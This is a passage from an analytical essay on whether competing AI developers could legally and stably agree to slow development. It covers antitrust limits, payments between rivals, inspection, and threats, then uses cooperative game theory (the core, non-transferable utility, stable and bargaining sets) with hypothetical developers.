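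Antitrust experts mostly agree with the officials. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reports a panel's views on whether agreements to slow down need special protection. Most respondents opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Department of Justice tells companies whether it intends to challenge a particular plan. One respondent was open to an exemption for explicit coordination. Another cited the *Professional Engineers* case and objected to any weighing of safety against competition, because agencies might then weigh other social goals too.

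For now the developers have little guidance. In guidelines issued in 2000, the agencies promised not to challenge collaborations whose members together held no more than 20 percent of the market. They withdrew those guidelines in December 2024 and began work on a replacement in February 2026 (Mondaq, *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*), but none had appeared by early December. The Department of Justice published AI guidance on 3 December, but STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) describes it as covering companies' own compliance programmes, not agreements between competitors. The old guidelines would hardly have helped, since the leading developers' combined share is surely far above 20 percent.

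In a more useful policy statement from 2014, the agencies said that companies could share technical information about cyberattacks with little antitrust risk. Mondaq considers the statement a good template for sharing information about flaws in AI models, but not for agreements on how fast to develop models or when to release them.

### The cartel objection

Critics suspect that a safety agreement would work as a cartel. *The “Safety” Cartel*, in the newsletter aicentral, points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model passes it. Established developers could choose tests that they already pass and that newcomers cannot afford. One of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts referred to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

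Defenders of coordination can reply that competition is part of the problem, since in Gan's model it makes laboratories go faster than is good even for the laboratories as a group. Customers who wait a year longer for a better product gain some protection from a catastrophe, whereas an ordinary cartel gives them nothing in return.

That is a good argument for some limit on speed but a poor one for letting the developers choose it, because they would profit from a stricter limit than safety required. Outside evaluators or a public body could set the limit instead. Payments would weaken the defenders' case, since a developer gives up less by accepting a limit if it is paid to do so.

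### The size of the payment and the duties of directors

Even if Congress made the payment legal, the paying developer would still have to find the money. Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026) reports that SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, was worth $1.77 trillion at its stock market offering in June. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of that month, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi. If Anthropic paid out all of it, that would compensate SpaceX for losing about 7 percent of its value, and Anthropic needs the money for cloud computing contracts of around $450 billion.

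The price of a rival's cooperation depends heavily on what the rival gives up. In Gan's illustration, a laboratory that falls a year behind the others loses half its chance of commercial leadership. If all the value of a $1.77 trillion company came from that chance, the company would want nearly $900 billion to wait a year alone. A joint slowdown should cost it much less because nobody falls behind. But A has several competitors and might have to pay each of them.

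A's directors would also have to justify giving shareholders' money to a competitor. US courts allow directors wide discretion in business decisions they make in good faith, so a board could defend the payment as protection against a disaster that would destroy the company. But directors have no discretion to knowingly break the law, so this barrier depends partly on whether the payment would violate antitrust law.

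Anthropic's directors have more freedom than most because the company is a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that it must balance stockholders' financial interests with the interests of the people its conduct affects and with its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. It is unclear whether Anthropic would use that freedom to pay a rival. thezvi concludes from the same filing that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators but will not otherwise slow down unless the whole industry does.

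### Checking that the rival has slowed down

Once A has paid, C has a reason to cheat. Suppose C would earn 12, not counting any payment, by secretly going fast while A goes slow. If A pays 3.5 in advance, C gets 15.5 by cheating and 10.5 by keeping its promise.

A could leave the money with a third party until inspectors have checked C's work. If they catch C cheating, A recovers the 3.5 and speeds up again, and C gets 10, as in an open race. Let *q* be the probability that they catch it in time. C keeps its promise if

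10*q* + 15.5(1 − *q*) ≤ 10.5,

which requires *q* to be at least 10/11, or about 91 percent. A could raise the payment to 3.9, almost the most it is willing to pay, but the inspectors would still have to catch C about 85 percent of the time. The more C can earn by cheating, the better the inspections have to be.

Inspection creates its own legal problem. To check C's pace, A would want to know how much C spends on training and when it plans to release its models. Mondaq lists both among the subjects that bring competitors close to breaking the law. Independent evaluators could reduce the problem by telling A only whether C had complied. Holland & Knight notes that each developer can admit such evaluators without any agreement with its competitors.

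### Paying for threats

A developer that pays for restraint gives its rivals a reason to look reckless. Suppose C announces that it will drop its remaining safeguards unless A pays. If C dropped them, A's payoff from a race would fall from 2 to 0 and C's from 10 to 9.5.

| | Original deal | Deal under threat |
|---|---|---|
| A's payoff without a deal | 2 | 0 |
| C's payoff without a deal | 10 | 9.5 |
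| Payment that splits the gain evenly | 3.5 | 4.25 |
| A's payoff with the deal | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| C's payoff with the deal | 10.5 | 11.25 |

C would hurt itself by carrying out the threat, but if A believes the threat, C gains 0.75. A's willingness to pay then leaves A with 1.75, less than the 2 it would have had in an ordinary race with no payments.

C could seek payment without threatening anyone, by letting its safety team shrink before negotiations begin. A start-up could also announce a dangerous project in the hope of being paid to stop. A might offer to pay only for improvements on a rival's past conduct, but the industry changes every few months, so it is hard to say what the rival would have done without payment. A could also resolve never to pay, but it would then lose honest deals as well as dishonest ones. The legal ban therefore helps a cautious developer in one way, by making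 its refusal to pay believable.

### What a law could change

Congress could remove the antitrust barrier by exempting payments for verified restraint, but the agencies could not remove it by themselves. They could issue guidance on which agreements they intend to challenge, and judges might find it persuasive, but Mondaq points out that private plaintiffs could still sue.

An exemption would also allow courts to enforce the contract, and directors could no longer be accused of approving an illegal payment. Congress could address some of the practical barriers too. It could give inspectors a right of access to data centres, although they might still miss too much. If it made minimum safeguards compulsory, C's threat to drop them would be less credible because carrying it out would be illegal. The size of the payment would remain a problem unless the government contributed.

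But a Congress willing to let A pay C to slow down could also order both to slow down. One of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts preferred regulating AI in advance to any exemption. Four nonprofit groups are seeking a similar result from a California court, which they asked in November to stop five companies from developing or deploying new models, as Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* reports. If a legislature or a court imposed the slowdown, A would no longer need C's consent and would have no reason to buy it.

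## Describing what a group can achieve without payments

When developers need each other's consent and cannot pay for it, a model of their bargaining has to specify what each would get from an agreement. The standard model's *characteristic function* gives only a total for each coalition *S*, written *v*(*S*), which is the most its members can earn together. For the cautious developer A and the commercial developer C, *v*({A}) = 2, *v*({C}) = 10 and *v*({A, C}) = 13, where 13 is the total from a joint slowdown.

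The number 13 does not show how the slowdown divides the payoff between A and C. An agreement worth 6 to A and 7 to C counts the same as one worth 2.5 and 10.5, because A could turn the first into the second by paying C 3.5. The assumption that one party can transfer payoff to another, with the recipient gaining exactly what the giver loses, is called *transferable utility* (TU). Using the characteristic function also requires assuming that a coalition's worth does not depend on what outsiders do, which is doubtful in a race.

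### When one number is enough

The usual justification for TU, as Martínez Mori and Toriello (2026), in *Linear Production Games with Non-transferable Utilities*, describe it, is that there is some divisible good, typically money, that every player values linearly. Each player's payoff is then *quasi-linear*, which means that it is the player's money plus a separate term for everything else:

*u* = *m* + *f*(policy).

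If A pays C one unit, A's payoff falls by 1 and C's rises by 1, whatever the policy is and however rich A and C are. The group can therefore pick the policy with the highest total payoff and divide that total as it likes.

Even when parties can trade freely, a single number may not describe what they can achieve together. In *Measurable, Transferable, Comparable Utility and Money*, Shubik (1966) gives an example with two traders and two goods, one of which the second trader values linearly and the first does not. If the first trader gets almost all the benefit, their payoffs are about 24 and 0. Other efficient trades give them 16 and 4, or 2 and 13. The total falls from about 24 to 20 to 15 as the second trader's share grows.

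Aumann (1960), in *Linearity of unrestrictedly transferable utilities*, proved that in games with three or more players, assuming that utility transfers without restriction is equivalent to assuming that each player's utility is linear in money. The equivalence fails for two players. A transferable-utility model of three developers therefore does not fit an owner with logarithmic utility, except as an approximation when the sums are small.

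In a market with many goods, people spend money on different things, and the condition becomes more complicated. Bergstrom and Varian (1985), in *When do market games have transferable utility?*, express it through *indirect utility*, the highest utility a person can reach with income *m* at prices *p*. Utility is transferable if person *i*'s indirect utility has the form

α(*p*)*m* + β*ᵢ*(*p*).

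The term β can differ from person to person, but α must be the same for everyone, which means that an extra dollar adds as much utility for a rich person as for a poor one.

Chiappori and Gugl (2020), in *Transferable utility and demand functions*, extend this to groups that also share public goods, which all members consume together. A common safety policy is a public good for the developers that adopt it. The value of a dollar may now depend on the policy, but under each policy it must still be the same for every member. Chiappori and Gugl conclude that the main drawback of assuming TU is that the members of a group can differ so little.

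Developers that disagree about risk can easily violate this condition. Suppose money is worthless after a catastrophe, so the expected value of a dollar equals the probability of survival. A believes going fast carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe and going slow carries none. C sees no risk in either. Under the slow policy a dollar is worth 1 to both, but under the fast policy it is worth 0.8 to A and 1 to C. Multiplying A's payoffs by 1.25 would make the values equal under the fast policy but unequal under the slow one. The total payoff therefore doesn't describe what the two companies can achieve, even if both care only about money.

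### A set in place of a number

*Von Neumann-Morgenstern solutions to cooperative games without side payments* (Aumann and Peleg, 1960) founded the theory of games with *non-transferable utility* (NTU), in which parties either cannot transfer payoffs one for one or cannot transfer them at all. In these games, each coalition *S* has a *feasible set*, *V*(*S*), instead of a single number. The set contains every list of payoffs, one per member, that the coalition can secure.

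*The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments* (Aumann, 1961) explains why the single number *v*(*S*) cannot describe what a coalition can achieve when its members cannot pay each other. With side payments, a coalition can secure exactly those lists of payoffs whose sum is at most *v*(*S*), so the number describes the whole set. Without them, the set can have almost any shape. If A and C cannot pay each other, *V*({A, C}) contains (6, 7) from the slowdown, (2, 10) from the race, and every pair of payoffs at or below one of these. It does not contain (2.5, 10.5), even though that pair has the same sum as (6, 7).

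Game theorists usually place three conditions on *V*(*S*):

- It is *closed*. If the coalition can get as close as it likes to a list of payoffs, it can also reach that list.
- It is *comprehensive*. If the coalition can secure a list, it can secure any list that gives no member more. The idea is that members can always throw payoff away.
- It is *bounded above*. Saad, Han and colleagues (2009), in *Coalitional Game Theory for Communication Networks*, apply this only to lists that give each member at least what it could get alone. Without that qualification, TU games would violate the condition, since one member could receive any amount if another went far enough into debt.

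Aumann also required *V*(*S*) to be convex, which means that the average of any two feasible lists is feasible too. This assumption is reasonable if the parties are willing to draw lots. Shubik gives the example of two people who inherit a painting worth 100 to one and 80 to the other. They are not allowed to sell it, neither can afford to buy the other out, and cutting it in half would destroy its value. Without a lottery, they can only choose between (100, 0) and (0, 80). A coin toss gives them 50 and 40 on average, and other odds give the other points on the line between the two outcomes. Two developers that both want to release a new model first could also toss a coin, but their boards seem unlikely to agree to it.

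A TU game is the special case in which

*V*(*S*) = all lists of payoffs whose sum is at most *v*(*S*).

The frontier of this set, where no member can gain unless another loses, is the plane on which the payoffs sum to *v*(*S*). For two players it is a straight line with slope −1, and for A and C the payoffs on that line sum to 13. Any TU game can be rewritten as an NTU game in this way, but most NTU games have feasible sets that no *v*(*S*) can reproduce.

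Payments are also of limited use in describing a good that the members must share. Martínez Mori and Toriello consider three bus riders who pay a dollar each. One lives in the suburbs and can use only a long, expensive line. The other two live downtown and can use either that line or a short one. All three could fund the long line together, but the downtown riders could use their two dollars to run the short line more often. The riders cannot divide a bus service like money, and each values the same timetable differently. Developers likewise cannot divide a common speed limit for AI development, and each values the same limit differently.

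### Efficiency without a total

An outcome is *efficient* if no other feasible outcome makes every party better off. With transferable utility (TU), only the policies with the highest total can be efficient. The race between A and C has a total of 12 and is inefficient, because both would be better off with a slowdown in which A pays C 3.5. If payments are impossible, the race and the slowdown are both efficient, since A prefers the slowdown and C prefers the race. Recommending one over the other then requires a reason besides efficiency.

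The slowdown's higher total, 13 against 12, is not such a reason if the payoffs are not amounts of a common currency, because their units are then arbitrary. C would make the same choices if all its payoffs were doubled. The race would then have a total of 2 + 20 = 22 and the slowdown 6 + 14 = 20, so the ranking would be reversed even though neither developer's preferences had changed.

In an extreme example from Shubik, two people divide two units of each of two goods to maximise the sum of their utilities. On one utility scale, the second person should get everything, but if the first person's utility is multiplied by 100, the first should get everything.

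Shubik distinguishes three assumptions that people often confuse. Utility is *measurable* if a person's choices between gambles determine its numerical values, apart from the zero point and the unit. It is *comparable* if one person's unit can be compared with another's, and *transferable* if there is a suitable means of payment. The two heirs could agree that the painting is worth more to one of them and still have no way to share its value. A government might judge that a slowdown helps A more than it hurts C. That could be a good argument for imposing the slowdown, but it gives C no reason to agree to one.

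### Who has the right to decide

In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining costs nothing, the parties will reach the most valuable outcome whoever holds the legal rights. Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, found dozens of inconsistent versions of this claim and set out a valid one in two parts. First, if the parties are rational and bargaining is free, the outcome will be efficient however rights are assigned. Second, the outcome will be the same under every assignment only if two further conditions hold. Utility must be "uniformly affine in private goods", which essentially means that a dollar is worth the same to everyone, and a party's wealth must not limit its ability to express what something is worth to it.

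The second part already failed in the dispute over C's safety test, where no sum could compensate A's owner. A disagreement about risk alone can also make it fail. Suppose A has 14 in cash and again sees a 20 percent risk in going fast, while C sees no risk and would earn 3 more by going fast. A's expected payoff is 14 under the slow policy and 0.8 × 14 = 11.2 under the fast one.

| | C is free to go fast | A can insist on going slow |
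|---|---|---|
| Who would have to pay | A | C |
| Most the buyer would pay | 2.8 | 3 |
| Least the seller would accept | 3 | 3.5 |
| Policy | Fast | Slow |

If C is free to go fast, A will pay at most 14 − 11.2 = 2.8 to stop it, which is less than C wants. If A can insist on going slow, it will give up that right for a payment *t* only if 0.8(14 + *t*) is at least 14, so *t* must be at least 3.5, which is more than C would gain. The policy therefore depends on who has the right to decide, even though payments are legal, every price is finite, and A has far more money than it is willing to spend.

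In this example, the fast policy is efficient when A's payoff is below 12, and the slow policy is efficient when it is above 12. The right to insist on going slow raises A's starting point from 11.2 to 14, which is above the 12 at which the two policies' frontiers cross. Chiappori and Gugl prove that this cannot happen with transferable utility, because every efficient outcome has the same level of the public good. If C shared A's estimate of the risk, the group would choose the slow policy under either rule.

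Chiappori and Gugl also show that a group can have the same public policy at every efficient outcome without satisfying TU. In one of their examples, the rate at which utility moves between two people is constant at any given prices but changes when prices change. Coase's conclusion can therefore hold where TU fails. But that is not a safe assumption when developers disagree about the danger, and a legislature that assigns the rights will partly be choosing the speed of development.

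### Limited payments

In many cases, the parties can transfer something to each other, but not as much as they like. Greco, Malizia and colleagues (2014), in *Non-Transferable Utility Coalitional Games via Mixed-Integer Linear Constraints*, model these cases by starting from a transferable utility (TU) game and restricting how members may share the total. In their example, three brothers divide the coins in a money box under their mother's rule that an older brother must get more, in proportion to age. The coins have fixed values, so the feasible set has gaps and is neither convex nor comprehensive.

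For A and C, a restriction might be a legal limit on what A can contribute to C's safety testing, or a tax on the transfer. The table shows the most C could get from a slowdown that leaves A with at least the 2 it gets from the race. C will agree only if it gets more than 10.

| Payments allowed from A to C | Most C can get | Can both gain? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | No |
| Up to 2 | 9 | No |
| Up to 3.5 | 10.5 | Yes |
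| Any amount, but a quarter is lost | 10 | No |
| Any amount, with nothing lost | 11 | Yes |

A payment limit of 3.5 still allows this deal, although it restricts how much of the gain C can claim. A limit of 2 is as bad as a ban on payments. Knowing that developers can make "some" payments to each other is therefore not very informative unless one also knows how much the reluctant party stands to lose.

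Transferable utility (TU) can still be a good approximation for small deals. Shubik suggests that an economy's frontier may be nearly flat over a limited range, and that the range should be judged by the size of the decision relative to total wealth. Splitting the cost of a new test for dangerous capabilities probably falls within that range, but negotiating over a year's delay or a risk to everyone's lives probably does not.

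### Parties that put safety strictly first

Using a feasible set of payoffs still requires a number for each party's payoff from each outcome. A party that gives safety strict priority has no such number if risks can vary continuously. The modeller then has to replace *V*(*S*) with the set of outcomes the coalition can bring about, describe each one by its policy, risk and any payments, and add each party's ranking of the outcomes. A coalition can still block a proposal if it can bring about an outcome that all its members rank higher.

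The assumption that a small change in an outcome makes only a small difference to a party no longer holds when the party puts safety strictly first. Such a party prefers a 1 percent risk with no money to a 1.001 percent risk with $10 billion, and it would still do so if the second risk were 1.000001 percent. If the two risks were equal, it would prefer the $10 billion. Results that rely on closed sets of payoffs may fail when a ranking jumps like this.

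The problem disappears if the parties choose from a short list of fixed agreements. The modeller can then number each party's options from worst to best and put those numbers in *V*(*S*), because an NTU model requires only each party's ranking of the outcomes. But adding these numbers across parties, or averaging them over a lottery, is meaningless.

### An example with three developers

Let A, B and C now be three developers, without the attitudes that A and C had before. Any two can sign a safety pact, and all three can sign an accord. For example, each pact might adopt a testing standard that suits one partner better than the other. Payoffs are gains over having no agreement, and a developer that stays out of a pact gets 0.

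| Agreement | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pact of A and B | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Pact of B and C | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Pact of A and C | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Accord of all three | 5 | 1.9 | 1 | 7.9 |

If the payoffs are amounts of money and the developers can pay each other, the totals give *v*(*S*). If they cannot pay each other, the last column gives each coalition's feasible set, where *x* is a developer's payoff.

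| Coalition | *v*(*S*) | *V*(*S*) |
|---|---|---|
| Any one developer | 0 | *x* ≤ 0 |
| A and B | 5 | *x*(A) ≤ 3 and *x*(B) ≤ 2 |
| B and C | 5 | *x*(B) ≤ 3 and *x*(C) ≤ 2 |
| A and C | 5 | *x*(A) ≤ 2 and *x*(C) ≤ 3 |
| A, B and C | 7.9 | At or below (5, 1.9, 1), (3, 2, 0), (0, 3, 2) or (2, 0, 3) |

The grand coalition's set includes the three pacts because all three developers can agree that two of them will sign a pact while the third stays out. Aumann required this property, called *superadditivity*, which means that separate coalitions can secure together whatever they can secure on their own.

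The three pairs have the same *v*(*S*), although they offer their members very different outcomes. With payments, A could sign with B, keep 1 and give B 4. Without payments, B can get at most 2 by signing with A and has to sign with C to get 3.

The size of B's payoff from the accord also matters only if payments are possible. If it were 0.1 instead of 1.9, B would still prefer either of its pacts to the accord, and the accord to nothing. But *v*({A, B, C}) would fall from 7.9 to 6.1, so developers who could make payments would have much less to share.

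The example leaves out lotteries. A coin toss between the accord and the pact of A and C would give the three developers 3.5, 0.95 and 2 on average, a combination that is not in *V*({A, B, C}). But after the toss, one of the two agreements would be in force, and a developer that disliked the result might try to get out of it. With payments, the developers can divide the 7.9 so that no pair would do better by leaving, whereas without payments or lotteries, every agreement in the table gives some pair a reason to leave.

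## Agreements that no group would leave

A coalition *blocks* an outcome if it can make all its members better off by acting alone. The *core* is the set of feasible outcomes that no coalition can block. Formally, coalition *S* blocks a list of payoffs *x* if its feasible set *V*(*S*) contains a list *y* with *yᵢ* > *xᵢ* for every member *i* of *S*. The idea goes back to the economist Francis Edgeworth in 1881, and Greco and colleagues credit Aumann with extending it to games without side payments in 1961.

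A single developer counts as a coalition, so it can block any deal that leaves it worse off than no deal. In the two-developer example, the commercial developer alone blocks the unpaid slowdown. If payments are possible, the core consists of the slowdowns in which the cautious developer pays between 3 and 4. With three developers, any two can also block a deal if they could both do better by making their own.

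### Why the three developers cannot settle

In the example with three developers and no payments or lotteries, some pair can block every agreement.

| Agreement | Payoffs of A, B and C | Blocked by | What the blocking pair gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accord of all three | 5, 1.9, 1 | B and C | 3 and 2 |
| Pact of A and B | 3, 2, 0 | B and C | 3 and 2 |
| Pact of B and C | 0, 3, 2 | A and C | 2 and 3 |
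| Pact of A and C | 2, 0, 3 | A and B | 3 and 2 |

The three pacts form a cycle in which B leaves A for C, C leaves B for A, and A leaves C for B. Any pair would also rather sign a pact than have no agreement, so the core is empty, meaning that every possible outcome has some group that would leave it.

The accord fails even though A gets 5 from it and would get nothing if B and C left. A would give up part of the 5 to keep them, but it has no way to transfer it. An empty core means that for any proposed agreement, two of the developers have a reason to hold out for a different one, though they may still sign.

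### How payments hold the accord together

If the developers can pay each other, they can divide the accord's total of 7.9 as they like, and each pair can do the same with its 5. Suppose A gives 0.7 to B and 1.6 to C. The payoffs are then 2.7, 2.6 and 2.6. Every pair gets at least 5.2 from the accord, which is more than the 5 it would get by leaving.

Other divisions would work too. B and C together must get at least 5, so A can get at most 2.9, and the same limit applies to B and to C. The core contains every division of 7.9 in which nobody gets more than 2.9, so A has to give away at least 2.1 of its 5.

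A could pay much less if the accord allowed payments and the pacts did not, as might happen if Congress exempted only industry-wide agreements from antitrust law. A payment of 1 to C would then be enough, giving A, B and C payoffs of 4, 1.9 and 2. B would still like to leave with C, but C would have no reason to go because it would get 2 either way. If the pacts also allowed payments, A's payment of 1 would no longer be enough, because B could pay C to leave with it and they could get 2.5 each.

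### A condition that guarantees a core

Herbert Scarf proved in 1967 that every *balanced* NTU game has a non-empty core. Shapley's *On Balanced Games Without Side Payments* (1972) gives a shorter proof and explains the condition.

A family of coalitions is balanced if each coalition can be given a weight so that, for every player, the weights of the coalitions containing that player add up to 1. The three pairs are balanced with a weight of ½ each, as if each developer divided its time equally between its two possible partners. Shapley calls balanced families generalised partitions. An ordinary partition, in which every player belongs to exactly one group, is the special case where all the weights are 1.

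A game is balanced if, for every balanced family, the grand coalition can match any list of payoffs that every coalition in the family could secure for its members. A can get 3 in a pact with B but only 2 in a pact with C, so 2 is the highest payoff available to it in both pacts. The limit is also 2 for B and C. The accord would therefore have to offer each developer at least 2, and the other balanced families add no further requirement. The accord offers B only 1.9 and C only 1, so the game is not balanced and Scarf's theorem does not guarantee an agreement that no group would leave.

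An accord that gave each developer 2 would be enough, because every pact gives one of its two members exactly 2, and that member would have no reason to leave the accord for the same payoff.

This argument works only if a blocking coalition must make *every* member better off. If the accord gave 2 to each developer, B would gain 1 by leaving with C, and C would gain nothing. B could persuade C with a tiny payment, but payments are impossible. Many theorists rule out such cases by assuming *non-levelness*, which implies that whenever a coalition can make one member better off without making the others worse off, it can make all of them better off. Bhattacharya (2022) objects in *A look back at the core of games in characteristic function form* that this reintroduces some transferability into games that are supposed to have none.

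When side payments are possible, as in TU games, whether the core is empty depends only on each coalition's total worth. The *Bondareva–Shapley theorem*, which Shapley and the mathematician Olga Bondareva proved independently in the 1960s, states that the core is non-empty if and only if, for every balanced family, the weighted sum of its coalitions' worths is no more than *v*(*N*), the worth of the grand coalition. For the three pairs, this sum is ½ × 5 + ½ × 5 + ½ × 5 = 7.5. The accord is worth 7.9, so a stable division exists.

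The two conditions can disagree in either direction. The table keeps the three pacts and changes only what the accord offers.

| Payoffs from the accord | Balanced without payments? | Is the accord in the core without payments? | Total | Is there a stable division with payments? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 1.9, 1 | No | No | 7.9 | Yes |
| 2, 2, 2 | Yes | Yes | 6 | No |
| 5, 1.9, 2 | No | Yes | 8.9 | Yes |

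The accord that gives everyone 2 is stable only if the developers cannot pay each other. If they can, any division of the total of 6 gives some pair at most 4 between them, and that pair could leave and share 5. Allowing payments could therefore break up a stable agreement, as well as make new ones possible.

### Why Scarf's condition is not necessary

The last row of the table shows an agreement that is in the core even though the game is not balanced. B gets 1.9, less than the 2 that balancedness requires. But B cannot leave without a partner, and neither A nor C would gain by joining B.

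The mathematician Louis Billera proposed a weaker condition that lets the members of a coalition count unequally. It still guarantees a core and covers more games, but it misses some games that have a core. *A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for the Non-emptiness of the Core* (Predtetchinski and Herings, 2004) discusses his counterexample, in which two players can divide 2 units between them in any way they like. If a third player joins, the most the three can get is 1, 1 and 0. This outcome is in the core, since the first two cannot both get more than 1 from a total of 2. But the pair could also choose 2 and 0, which the three together cannot match. No fixed set of weights makes the game balanced.

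Predtetchinski and Herings close the gap by letting the weights change with the payoffs under discussion. A game then has a non-empty core if and only if suitable weights exist. However, to prove that every game with a non-empty core meets this condition, they construct the weights from an outcome already known to be in the core, so the result is not a quick way to find a stable agreement.

When there are only a few developers, it is simpler to check every coalition, since five developers can form only 31. This becomes impractical in larger groups. Martínez Mori and Toriello prove that deciding whether a proposal is in the core is co-NP-complete in their model of shared public goods, so there is probably no fast general method.

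Balancedness is a reasonable assumption for some markets. Shapley shows that it holds in a model where people trade and produce divisible goods and like an average of two bundles at least as much as the worse one. If someone could get one bundle in one coalition and another bundle in a second, the grand coalition can give that person a mixture of the two. Developers can sometimes mix several agreements in a similar way. But if an agreement adopts a testing standard that they cannot average with a different standard, their game may not be balanced.

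### What remains when the core is empty

A blocking coalition considers only its immediate payoffs. B and C leave the accord for payoffs of 3 and 2, even though A could then win C over and leave B with nothing. Game theorists have proposed other tests of stability that differ mainly in how much of the later bargaining a group takes into account. The table shows the results of these tests for the accord, the three pacts and the case of no agreement, again without side payments.

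| Concept | What a group considers before it moves | Which outcomes pass |
|---|---|---|
| Core | What it gets immediately | None |
| Stable set | What it gets immediately, if the new outcome is itself accepted | No such set exists |
| Bargaining set | Whether a developer left behind has a reply | None |
| Farsighted stable set | Where a chain of later moves could take it | No such set exists |
| Largest consistent set | Whether any later move could spoil its gain | All five |

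John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced **stable sets** in 1944. One outcome *dominates* another if some coalition can bring it about and all the coalition's members prefer it. A set of outcomes is stable if no outcome in the set dominates another and every outcome outside it is dominated by one inside. They thought of such a set as a standard of behaviour that holds once everyone accepts it, because no outcome in it dominates another.

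Stable sets can exist where the core is empty. Suppose any two of three developers can share 1 unit and leave the third with nothing. Some pair can then block any division, but the three outcomes in which two developers get ½ each form a stable set. Moving from one of these outcomes to another benefits only one developer, who cannot make the move alone. In any other division of the unit, at least two developers get less than ½, and they can leave and take ½ each.

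A, B and C have no stable set. A stable set could not contain two of the pacts, because one would dominate the other. Suppose the only pact it contains is that of A and B. The pact of B and C is then outside the set, and so is the only outcome that dominates it, the pact of A and C. The same problem arises with either of the other pacts. Including the accord does not help, because it dominates none of the pacts. Ray and Vohra (2015), in *Supplement to “The Farsighted Stable Set”*, use the same three pacts, without the accord, as an example of a game with no stable set.

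Von Neumann and Morgenstern had insisted that there could be "no concessions as regards existence" of stable sets. Ray and Vohra recount that Richard Stearns found an NTU game without a stable set in 1964, and that William Lucas found a ten-player TU game without one in 1968.

The **bargaining set** allows one reply to a developer that is about to be left behind. Greco and colleagues define it through objections. Developer *i* has an objection against *j* if *i* can join a coalition without *j* in which every member does better than under the current proposal. Developer *j* can counter if it can form a coalition without *i* that gives each member at least what the proposal gave it, and gives any developer in both coalitions at least what *i* offered. An objection is *justified* if *j* cannot counter it. The bargaining set contains the efficient outcomes that give every developer at least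 what it could get alone and face no justified objection.

An agreement can survive an objection if the party it targets has a reply. Suppose the accord worth 6 with payments, whose core is empty, is divided equally, so that each party gets 2. A may object against B by offering C 2.9 and keeping 2.1. B can reply by making C the same offer and also keeping 2.1. B can match any offer A could make, so the equal split is in the bargaining set. It is the only division that is.

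Without payments, A cannot answer B's threat to leave the original accord with C. A needs a coalition that still gives it 5, but its pact with C gives it only 2, so B's objection is justified. Every other efficient outcome, including the pacts, also faces a justified objection, so the bargaining set is empty. With payments, the set is nonempty whenever the grand coalition can give each developer at least what it would get alone. *Existence of general bargaining sets for cooperative games without side payments* (Billera, 1970) uses broader definitions of the set to obtain existence results when payments are impossible.

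### Developers that look further ahead

In 1974 the economist John Harsanyi criticised stable sets for assuming that coalitions are shortsighted. A coalition may accept a temporary loss because it expects others to react in a way that benefits it.

B could do this under the accord. If it leaves alone, it gets 0 at first, and A and C sign their pact. A then gets 2, but it would rather join B and get 3. B ends up with 2, slightly more than the 1.9 it had before leaving. An outcome *farsightedly dominates* another if a chain of such moves leads from the other outcome to it, and every group that moves prefers the final outcome to the one it moved from. A farsighted stable set is a stable set defined using this kind of domination.

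Foresight does not help the three developers settle on an outcome. For any two of the five outcomes, a chain of moves leads from at least one to the other, so a farsighted stable set could contain only one outcome. Chains would have to lead to that outcome from each of the other four, and no outcome meets this condition. For example, no chain leads from the pact between B and C to the accord, because both would be worse off under the accord.

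Ray and Vohra (2013) argue in *The Farsighted Stable Set* that Harsanyi's definition is flawed because it allows a departing coalition to dictate what everyone else gets. A theorem they cite shows how much this matters in games with payments. In the example with a total of 7.9, Harsanyi's definition would count the division 5, 1.9 and 1 as stable, even though B and C could leave and share 5 instead of 2.9, and would rule out 2.7, 2.6 and 2.6, which no pair can improve on.

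Ray and Vohra instead let a coalition decide only its own members' payoffs. In a game with payments, any division that gives every smaller coalition strictly more than it could earn alone is then the only member of a farsighted stable set. The division 2.7, 2.6 and 2.6 meets this condition, so the payments that stop B and C from leaving for an immediate gain also protect the accord from more elaborate plans. Lucas's ten-player game also has a farsighted stable set. In 2015 it was still unknown whether every game with payments has one.

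Farsighted domination relies on optimistic assumptions about how others will behave. Ray and Vohra (2019), in *Maximality in the Farsighted Stable Set*, point out that a coalition in the chain might do better by moving elsewhere, or that another coalition might intervene. B's plan has this weakness. After B walks out, A could join B and get 3, but A could also leave C and propose the accord again, which is worth 5 to A. With no better offer, B and C might accept, which would put B back at 1.9.

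The *largest consistent set* makes the opposite assumption. Michael Chwe introduced it in *Farsighted Coalitional Stability* for groups that form freely, act publicly and consider every possible reaction, but cannot make binding contracts. A group will not move if doing so might lead to even one stable outcome in which some member is no better off. B and C may then stay in the accord, because C might later desert B. Two developers with no agreement may also refuse to sign a pact, because one of them might be abandoned. *Farsighted Coalitional Stability in TU-Games* (Béal, Durieu and Solal, 2007) proves that every game with payments has a non-empty largest consistent set, but that guarantee is of little use here because the set contains all five outcomes, including no agreement.

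These concepts also do not help much when the core is too large. Every stable set contains the whole core. So does the bargaining set, because outcomes in the core face no objections and therefore no justified ones. In a game with side payments, a single division can form a farsighted stable set by itself, but so can almost any other division in the core. Choosing one agreement to recommend requires a criterion of fairness or bargaining strength.

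### The objection that developers cannot bind each other

The core assumes that agreements are binding, but AI developers have little means of enforcing theirs.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the slowdown that gives two developers 6 each is in the core, because a developer can guarantee itself only 3. Without enforcement, the agreement could still collapse quickly, because each developer would speed up in the hope of getting 8 by going fast alone.

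The core is still useful for testing whether developers would sign a proposed accord, which comes before any question of enforcement. Better enforcement would not make B and C sign when they prefer their own pact. But this does not justify treating the core as a forecast, because weak enforcement also undermines the pacts that threaten an accord. B might stay in the accord because it does not trust C to keep a separate promise, and the accord would then last even though it is outside the core.

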